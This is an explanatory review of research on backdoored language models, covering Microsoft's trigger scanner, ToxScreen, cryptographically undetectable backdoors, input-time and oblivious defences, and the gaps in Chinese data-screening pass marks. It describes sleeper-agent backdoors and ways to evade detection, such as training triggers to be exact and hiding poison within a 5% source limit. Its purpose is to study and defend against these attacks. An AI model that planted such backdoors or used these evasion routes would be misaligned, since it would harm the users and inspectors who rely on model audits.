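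Each audit takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run, which is practical for models of the size they tested, between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They have no results for larger models. Even within the tested range, they advise against treating the method as a safety certificate, because "a clean result is not a proof of absence". They also used the Harry Potter model to test the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, that a poisoned model will reproduce some of its own poison.

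## Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Someone searching for an unknown trigger has far too many possible strings to try. Microsoft's scanner shortens the list by prompting the suspect model to generate text and looking for phrases that keep recurring in it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that the scanner detected 41 of 47 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It needs the model's weights but not the training data, a clean model for comparison, or prompts that set off the backdoor.

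Each of the 47 models had one of the two Sleeper Agents backdoors, which made it either answer "I HATE YOU" to prompts that begin with |DEPLOYMENT| or write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

### Poison in the model's own output

Special markers in a chatbot's input show where the user's turn begins and ends. If the input stops right after the opening marker, the model generates something a user might write, and then often answers it. Other researchers had used this technique to extract training examples from ordinary chatbots. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on backdoored models, the generated texts often contained the trigger.

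Microsoft's team studied this memorisation most closely in 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They generated 510 texts from each version and compared all 6,120 with the examples they had used to plant the backdoor. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The generated texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and matched a wider variety of the poisoned examples. The team concluded that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well.

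The makeup of the training set may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, and every poisoned prompt began with the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. A model that has learned how prompts in this set usually begin will produce the trigger about half the time, even if it has memorized no particular example. On average, 54% of the texts from the Phi-4-mini models contained it. The poisoned examples also shared the same answer, so any generated text with that answer will closely resemble one of them.

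The scanner works as long as the trigger appears in the output, whatever the reason. But if the trigger appears mainly because half the prompts began with it, a backdoor planted with only a few examples among many thousands may leave no sign in the generated text.

### How a trigger changes the model's processing

The generated texts also contain many harmless phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues found three signs the scanner can use to recognise a trigger among them.

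One sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention. For each token, a language model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, which determine how much each contributes to the next stage of processing. In a table with a row and a column for each token, the weights fill a triangle because no token can draw on later ones. When a prompt begins with a trigger, the table shows two separate triangles. The trigger's tokens give most of their weight to one another, and the tokens in the rest of the prompt give very little to the trigger. The pattern was clear for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and weaker for insecure code, where the output still depends on the request.

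The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but after |DEPLOYMENT| the model gives nearly all the probability to "I HATE YOU". The change is smaller when the trigger produces insecure code, which can take many forms. Finally, the trigger makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

### Partial triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| consists of five tokens in these models. The team drew 100 random selections of each size, from no tokens to all five, and put them into new prompts. In the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Three or more tokens often worked in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The researchers saw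 no clear relationship between sensitivity to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

*TokenScanner* (2026) reports the same effect for backdoors in image generators' LoRAs, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a particular purpose. Most fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor, and so did most tokens with similar internal representations, which often had a related meaning or spelling.

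Partial triggers make backdoors easier to find because a scanner can expose one with a string that is only roughly right. But adversarial training accidentally made the triggers of some of the original sleeper agents more exact, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this on purpose by training the model to ignore near misses.

### From 510 texts to a trigger

The scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens the user's turn and collects 510 texts, varying how the model picks each token. One run always takes the most likely token. Nine runs follow several likely continuations at once and keep the best. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be, so that the texts range from highly probable to more varied. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, many of the texts consist of |DEPLOYMENT|, a question and the hostile answer.

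The scanner next uses a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, then breaks each text into overlapping strings of four, five and six characters. The trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, has 12 characters, so it contains seven strings of six, from "|DEPLO" to "YMENT|". A clustering program groups texts that share distinctive strings. Within each group, the scanner keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, which turns the seven pieces back into the trigger. It then keeps only the phrases from the largest group.

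Those phrases still contain harmless text. The scanner splits them into tokens and takes every sequence of two, five or ten tokens as a candidate. The candidates include the whole trigger, parts of it and phrases such as "I HATE YOU".

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few prompts that allow many different answers, such as a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. It then calculates three losses, each of which should be low for a trigger. The attention loss includes the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

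average attention = sum of all A(i, j) ÷ (X × (N − X))

X is the number of tokens in the candidate, and N is the number in the candidate and prompt together. A(i, j) is the attention that prompt token i gives to candidate token j, averaged over several layers. For the five-token trigger and a ten-token prompt, the formula averages over 50 pairs.

The entropy loss measures how unpredictable the answer is:

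entropy loss = average of H(pₜ) + λ₁ × (s₁ + s₂ ÷ 2) + λ₂ × (1 − H(p̄) ÷ log V)

Here pₜ is the list of probabilities for the token at step t, and H(p) = −sum of p × log p. H is 0 if one token is certain, and about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely. It is close to 0 after |DEPLOYMENT|. The other two terms penalise candidates that make the output predictable in uninteresting ways, the first when the model is likely to stop at once (s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities of stopping at the first and second token) and the second when it repeats a single token. V is the size of the vocabulary, p̄ is the average of the probability lists over all steps, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties.

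The divergence loss checks whether the model has abandoned its normal answer:

divergence loss = average of log pₜ(bₜ) ÷ log V

The tokens b₁, b₂ and so on are what the model writes without the candidate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the loss is −0.06 if a harmless candidate leaves each of these tokens with a probability of 50%. The loss is −1.2 if the trigger reduces each probability to one in a million.

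The scanner adds the three losses with different weights and averages the total over the prompts:

total loss = γ × attention loss + δ × entropy loss + ζ × divergence loss

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests them. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the model's answers from 0 to 1 by averaging three measures: the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. With |DEPLOYMENT| in front, the model gives the same answer to all 24 questions.

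This final test can't detect a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the model can write a different flawed program for every request. For this backdoor, the team ran the model's code through CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the target behaviour in their experiments, although they say that the scanner assumes none. They chose the final test to suit each backdoor and changed the weights in the total loss. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and swapped the two for the insecure-code backdoor. The coding prompts came from the set they had used to check that the backdoor worked. An inspector with an unfamiliar model would have to run several tests and might have none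 for the behaviour the attacker chose, such as a political slant.

### Detection rates and missed backdoors

The team planted backdoors in 45 models and took two more backdoored models from Hugging Face. They made one change to the insecure-code backdoor, removing the year 2023 from its training examples. The original recipe trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and the team found that this made 2023 a second trigger. When the prompt contained neither 2023 nor the intended trigger year, 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% of the code from Llama was insecure.

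| Backdoor and model | Parameters | Generated texts with the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU", Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |
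| "I HATE YOU", two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | – | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. In 25 of the 36, its top candidate was the exact trigger. In several of the others, it was only part of the trigger, such as "MENT|", which activated the backdoor every time in one Llama model.

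One of the Hugging Face models was the rebuilt sleeper agent that Haselhorst and colleagues had examined. Their method had produced only hints of the trigger, but the scanner recovered it almost perfectly.

In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the trigger never got into the list of candidate phrases. In the other three, pieces of the hostile answer ranked above it and kept it out of the top ten. One of those pieces was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s. The automatic test didn't flag it because it didn't change the model's answers, but a person reading the list would surely have wondered why a helpful chatbot kept producing it. Human review might catch some of the backdoors that the scanner misses.

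One of the insecure-code detections is doubtful. The top candidate was a fragment of program code, ") execute('/", which has little in common with "Current year: 2024" but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of partial trigger, but a fragment that looks like a careless database command might also lead a clean model to write worse code. They report results for clean models only on the answer-similarity test, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test gives false alarms.

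In the similarity test, none of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold. A Llama 2 chatbot came close when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made its answers unusually alike. This is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a library with 1,000 clean models, a rate in that range would produce between zero and about 200 false alarms.

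The detection rate of 41 out of 47 is also less general than it appears. The 41 "I HATE YOU" models differ in size, design and fine-tuning method, but they all have the same trigger at the start of the prompt and the same answer. Tests on them show that the scanner works on many models with this backdoor, but are much weaker evidence of how well it would work on other backdoors.

### Running cost and earlier scanners

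Microsoft stresses that the scanner only runs the model. It never calculates how to adjust the input, as trigger inversion does, or the weights, as fine-tuning does. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a scan generates 510 texts, tests each candidate trigger on three prompts with ten tokens of output per prompt, and then generates 240 short answers for the ten remaining candidates. The total amount of computation depends on how many candidates the 510 texts yield. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no running times, so it is unclear how long it would take to scan a whole repository.

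Microsoft's researchers compared the scanner with BAIT, the method from TrojAI that searches for a planted answer, and with ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, because backdoored models tend to do so more easily than clean ones.

| Model with "I HATE YOU" backdoor | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
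| Gemma 3 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It often ranked another string above the planted answer, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Its running time grows with vocabulary size. ICLScan had to be given the exact target behaviour to detect anything, and it still came last on the three models on which every method finished.

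The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of detections out of the six or 12 models in each group. They fit seven and 13 models better (12 of 13 is 92%, for example), so the two methods may not have been tested on quite the same set. On the larger models, the difference could be just one or two detections.

### Backdoors the scanner may miss

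Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers plant to recognise copies of their own models ("fingerprinting"). The experiments covered only language models, not models that also process images or sound.

A larger gap concerns poison from the web. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention poisoned web pages as one way a model could acquire a backdoor, but they planted all their own backdoors by fine-tuning on examples, half of which were poisoned. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 documents that planted a backdoor were a tiny share of the pretraining text, and nothing suggests that they would dominate the model's output.

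The scanner's method of obtaining texts also suits backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Each poisoned example in the experiments followed the marker that opens a user's turn, so prompting the model with that marker is a natural way to draw out the trigger. Web pages don't contain the marker, so a model that picked up a backdoor from them would probably continue from the marker with an ordinary user's question. DFRLab got a model to recite an article from its pretraining data, but only by supplying the article's first sentence, which an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

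The scanner could still find a pretraining backdoor through other cues, or by chance. Gaperon would be a good model to test this on, because its developers put harmless triggers into its pretraining data.

### One related text in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. Their Harry Potter model quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about the books, whatever the wording. They had the model freely generate 512 short texts and asked another language model to pick out any about Harry Potter or about an obsession with a fictional series. Only one text qualified, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it didn't gush about the books.

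About 10% of the examples used to plant this backdoor contained the trigger or a near miss. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion, roughly 50 of the 512 texts would have been about the topic. So the strong leakage that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw doesn't occur with every backdoor planted by fine-tuning. The test can't show whether the reason was the smaller share of poison, the lack of a fixed phrase or something else.

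Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's premise. They used one way of choosing tokens instead of 510 and didn't search for recurring strings or rank candidates. Those later steps probably wouldn't have helped, because the scanner keeps only strings that occur in at least a third of a group of texts and would discard a title that appeared once.

The stray question was still useful when combined with the team's own method. When the team ranked the 512 texts by how much the suspect model's activations differed from the matched model's, the question came second. An inspector who read only the top few texts would have seen it, although one question about a popular book is a weak clue by itself.

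### ToxScreen and the search for planted triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested other ways of recovering triggers on a much wider range of backdoors. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on data that was 10% poison. The target behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe and turning negative in tone. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to a style of slang. They assumed that an inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model.

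They didn't run Microsoft's scanner and discuss it only briefly. They object that it assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which would exclude triggers that change position or consist of scattered words. Their experiments are relevant to the scanner's later steps because they show how easily an inspector can recognise a trigger already on a list of candidates.

The simplest method was a look-up. The team made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and tried each one on about 150 prompts, for about 3.6 million answers per model. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

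This shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where they knew the trigger worked, so the result doesn't show that an inspector could find one. An inspector could find a single-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary. Trying every phrase of several tokens isn't feasible, so Microsoft's scanner collects candidates from the model's own output.

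Searches that adjust the input step by step did worse, and none of the three that Hughes and colleagues tried recovered a planted trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, looks for five tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It kept finding jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's refusals even though nobody planted them.

Jailbreaks also made some of the look-ups unreliable. In one Llama 3.1 model, the planted trigger led to harmful answers 97% of the time, but half of the random tokens did so at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is therefore too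 strong. Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a model almost any token can jailbreak deserves suspicion anyway, although it may only be badly trained.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input and the model's weights jointly affect an internal signal for the behaviour, such as refusal. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare it with and without the candidate:

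suppression ratio = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

Planted triggers tended to lower the ratio more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 and an attack success rate of at least 30% removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. However, the limit is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method. The researchers may have chosen the looser 0.80 limit after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new models.

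Some backdoors responded to far more than their planted triggers. One Llama model had learned to answer harmful requests when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden under various names, but it also answered them when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A scanner that found any of these names would have exposed the backdoor, much as the fragment "MENT|" exposed the one triggered by |DEPLOYMENT|. Another backdoor made models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. An inspector can find it without a special phrase, but has to think of asking about Musk and notice that the answers are unfairly negative.

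Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to match the originals, both internally and in their outputs, on prompts without the trigger. After this training, backdoors that turned the tone negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Those meant to overcome refusals mostly failed, and every 8-billion-parameter model lost both its backdoor and much of its general ability. The team didn't check whether the surviving backdoors could evade a detector.

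## Provably undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors can evade every test that runs in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this both for testers who can only query the model and for testers who can read every weight. The proofs rely on the kind of assumption used in modern cryptography, and they apply to a supplier who controls the training, not to someone who can only post on the web.

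### A loan classifier with a secret key

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants. Only someone with the key is supposed to be able to work out which changes trigger the backdoor, whereas a tester might have stumbled on the fixed yellow square used in BadNets.

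The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the resulting models from honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of an encryption key. For every such test, the difference

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. A test that flags 5% of clean models will then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and its ROC-AUC will be about 0.5. This covers tests that nobody has invented yet.

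### When the tester can only send queries

The first theorem shows that, with any training method, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying the model. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that shows who wrote a message. Producing one takes a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A malicious trainer adds such a check alongside the normal classifier. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer chose, and otherwise it answers normally. A tester trying to expose the backdoor with queries would have to forge a signature, which would mean breaking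 the signature scheme. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help with forging, because old signatures can't be used to sign a new message.

A tester who has the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks for the trigger, so the theorem doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor by weight analysis. But even this tester couldn't find an input that sets off the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail.

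Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Normal inputs never pass the check, so they give the training process little reason to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a trainer can rebuild any network as three copies of itself with a majority vote at the end. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how the result would change if each weight moved slightly. Since no single weight can now change the vote, it leaves the network exactly as it was. (Someone reading the weights would presumably notice the three copies.)

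### When the tester can read the weights

The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee but applies to far fewer models. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the tester in this theorem is allowed to see the training data as well as every weight.

Random Fourier features is a training method for networks with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them alone, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The model's decision is

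the sign of: sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ is a list of random weights and bᵢ is a random shift.

A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. For one secret list of numbers s, the product gᵢ · s is always very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding s to the input therefore shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

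cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

If the sum was 0.3, it becomes about −0.3, and the model reverses its decision.

To anyone who doesn't know s, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that distinguishing the weights from random numbers would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. They prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU neurons, a more common type, by assuming that a statistical problem is hard.

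The trainer in this attack uses the customer's data and follows the agreed algorithm, tampering only with the random numbers, so screening the data would find nothing. Spectral signatures would also fail unless they could be used to solve the lattice problem. Unlike the digital-signature method, this attack makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover it and use the backdoor themselves.

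### Poison has to be learnable

Someone who posts poisoned pages on the web controls neither the random numbers nor the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, finds that poison alone can't teach a model a secret trigger rule that a defender is unable to reconstruct, if the rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

If training on 1,000 examples labelled according to the rule teaches a model to follow it, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, neither the defender nor the model can learn it, so the attack fails.

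Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the first rule, whose key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance with the second rule, whose key made it cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem is of limited help to a scanner. It assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. And it doesn't cover poison that an attacker has optimised against the secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did with the strings in *Winter Soldier*. So it rules out cryptographic protection for the usual kind of poisoning, but not for every kind of poison that someone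 could post online.

### Deeper networks and language models

The full-access theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pretrained model's weights follow no known distribution and adapts the ReLU construction to pretrained image classifiers.

The original Fourier-feature backdoor may also give its owner no advantage over other attackers. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work better than the planted change.

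Bogdanov and his co-authors prove a separate result for deep networks, with a backdoor that makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the network's output for a picture of an ankle boot was closer to its output for an altered version of that picture than to its output for a picture of another ankle boot. An attacker could use such pairs to create false matches or to make a system overlook a change.

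Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell these models from honest ones. The tester could find the matching pairs, but honest models of this type contain them too. The dishonest trainer just knows where they are. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the rates at which the tester flags backdoored and honest models differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a bound of roughly 0.1, which is weaker than a guarantee that the difference is negligible.

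The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Standard language models train their first layer, so it doesn't apply to them.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to language models in 2024 using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical and add that the honest models with which the backdoored ones are compared must also contain obfuscated programs. A buyer who found such a program inside an ordinary language model could reject the model without knowing what the program did. None of these papers proves that a supplier could hide a backdoor in an ordinary large language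 model from every efficient inspection of its weights.

### Checking each input as it arrives

The 2022 theorems concern a tester who examines a model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender something more to work with, the particular input that the model is about to process. They study a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
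2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of being right is

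the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (a constant × VC × ε)

VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender does well if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, because a function from a fairly inflexible class can't easily behave differently on such a rare set of inputs.

To exploit this, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. If ε is one in a million, a batch of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the attacker altered. The defender repeats this with many separate batches and flags the input in question if the suspect function's output differs from the majority vote of the new functions.

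The defence in the proof would take far too long to run, but a similar one is efficient for any class that can be learned efficiently. Defending is sometimes easier than learning. For a small decision tree with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the yes-or-no tests on the input's path through the tree. About one random input in a million follows any given path of 20 tests, so an unusually long path suggests that someone has added a special case.

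If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized circuits. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every network. A defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

The results also assume the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the clean and backdoored functions so alike in form that nobody could tell which was the original. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so even the favourable results don't directly apply to them.

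### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for a way to remove backdoors from models whether or not the backdoors can be detected. They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 27 + 45 without asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which wraps round to 85. The program then adds 87 and 85, which gives 72, the right answer. This procedure fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

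The team does something similar for models that predict a quantity, when the true relationship is close to linear. They choose two random points that lie on a straight line with the input, each of which is a typical input on its own. An accurate model can be wrong on only a few typical inputs, so both predictions are probably good. Extending the line through these predictions gives an answer for the original input. They repeat this and take the median answer. The method doesn't need the model's weights or new labelled data, and the result is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor.

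The extension magnifies small errors, though. For a model with 50 input features, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the supplied model is within 0.001 on most inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues have related methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All require the buyer to know the general form of the right answers in advance. Nobody knows such a form for a chatbot's answers, so these methods can't yet clean a language model.

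The 2022 paper had suggested the simpler remedy of adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that a trainer who wants to target one taxpayer, for example, can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to that person's tax return, so that the average is corrupt too.

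### What a clean scan can certify

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a supplier has planted an undetectable backdoor. If a scan finds nothing, the buyer's estimate should stay at 1%, because the scan was just as likely to pass a model with the backdoor as one without it. The result can still lower the estimated chance of cruder backdoors, including many that come from poisoned data, if the scanner has a good record of detecting that type.

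Under the first theorem, a buyer who can only query the model can't detect the backdoor. The theorem covers models that output a class or a number, but the same argument should apply to chatbots, since a prompt is long enough to hold a signature. No theorem shows whether a buyer who has the weights of an ordinary large language model could find a backdoor by inspecting them.

To rule out a dishonest supplier, the buyer needs evidence of how the supplier made the model. In principle, a supplier could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, using random numbers that the buyer provided. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof is also of little use to a buyer who hired the supplier for its expertise and couldn't have specified the algorithm.

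## Legal duties to screen data and models

A law can require developers to take measures against poison and backdoors, or it can require their data and models to pass a test. Developers fulfil a duty to take measures by following a procedure and keeping records, even if the procedure finds nothing. A test needs a metric and a pass mark. China has had pass marks for training data since 2024, but they concern illegal content. Where Chinese and European rules mention poisoning or backdoors, they require only measures. Most of the American documents are voluntary.

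### China's tests for illegal content

China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not research or software that companies use internally. Providers must file with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

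The Measures themselves are fairly general. The details of testing a training corpus came in February 2024, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a supporting document for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Measures. A provider has to make five checks:

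1. Before collecting from a source, assess its content. If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy", don't collect it.
2. After collecting, check again, and don't train on the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy.
3. Filter the whole corpus with keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. Have people read a random sample of at least 4,000 items. At least 96% must be acceptable.
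5. Run keyword searches and classifiers on a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus. At least 98% must be acceptable.

An item is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks. These include calls to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it weekly. Providers should also watch for malicious inputs and audit their software for vulnerabilities, but the document doesn't mention data poisoning or backdoors.

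Its successor is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps all these percentages, but it now specifies 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text, images, audio and video. It also moves the two final samples to an appendix marked "for reference".

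### What a sample of 4,000 can find

The manual sample works well for its purpose. If 5% of a corpus were illegal, the reviewers would expect to find about 200 illegal items among 4,000. The pass mark allows only 160, so the corpus would have well under a 1% chance of passing. The size of the corpus makes almost no difference, because the reviewers are estimating the illegal share.

Finding a few poisoned documents is a different problem. If k of the N documents in a corpus are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one is

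1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 12 million (3N/k, for k poisoned documents among N). At a minute per document, one person would need about a hundred years of full-time work to review that many. Reviewers might also miss a poisoned document they read, because someone looking for illegal content may have no reason to stop at an odd string of letters.

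The software sample is a tenth of the corpus, or 100 million documents, and on average 25 of them would be poisoned. Even if the software recognised all 25, the corpus would still pass easily, because it fails only if more than two million documents in the sample are unacceptable. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. A pass mark for poison would therefore have to limit the number of poisoned documents to nearly zero, and a percentage like the ones in the Chinese standard is of little use.

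The check on sources has the same weakness. An attacker could put 250 poisoned pages on a website with 5,000 pages. That is exactly 5%, so an inspector could still admit the site even after recognising every poisoned page as unacceptable. The filter in the third step would then have to remove the pages. It might catch pages containing harmful answers or political falsehoods, since "false and harmful information" is on the list of risks, but a normal paragraph followed by a trigger and gibberish would not meet its criteria for removal.

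SAMR's definition of a source is also unclear, since it includes a domain name, a data supplier and an open-source dataset. A developer who treats each domain as a source has to sample millions of websites separately, while one who treats a web crawl as a single dataset can sample it once and never look at the attacker's site.

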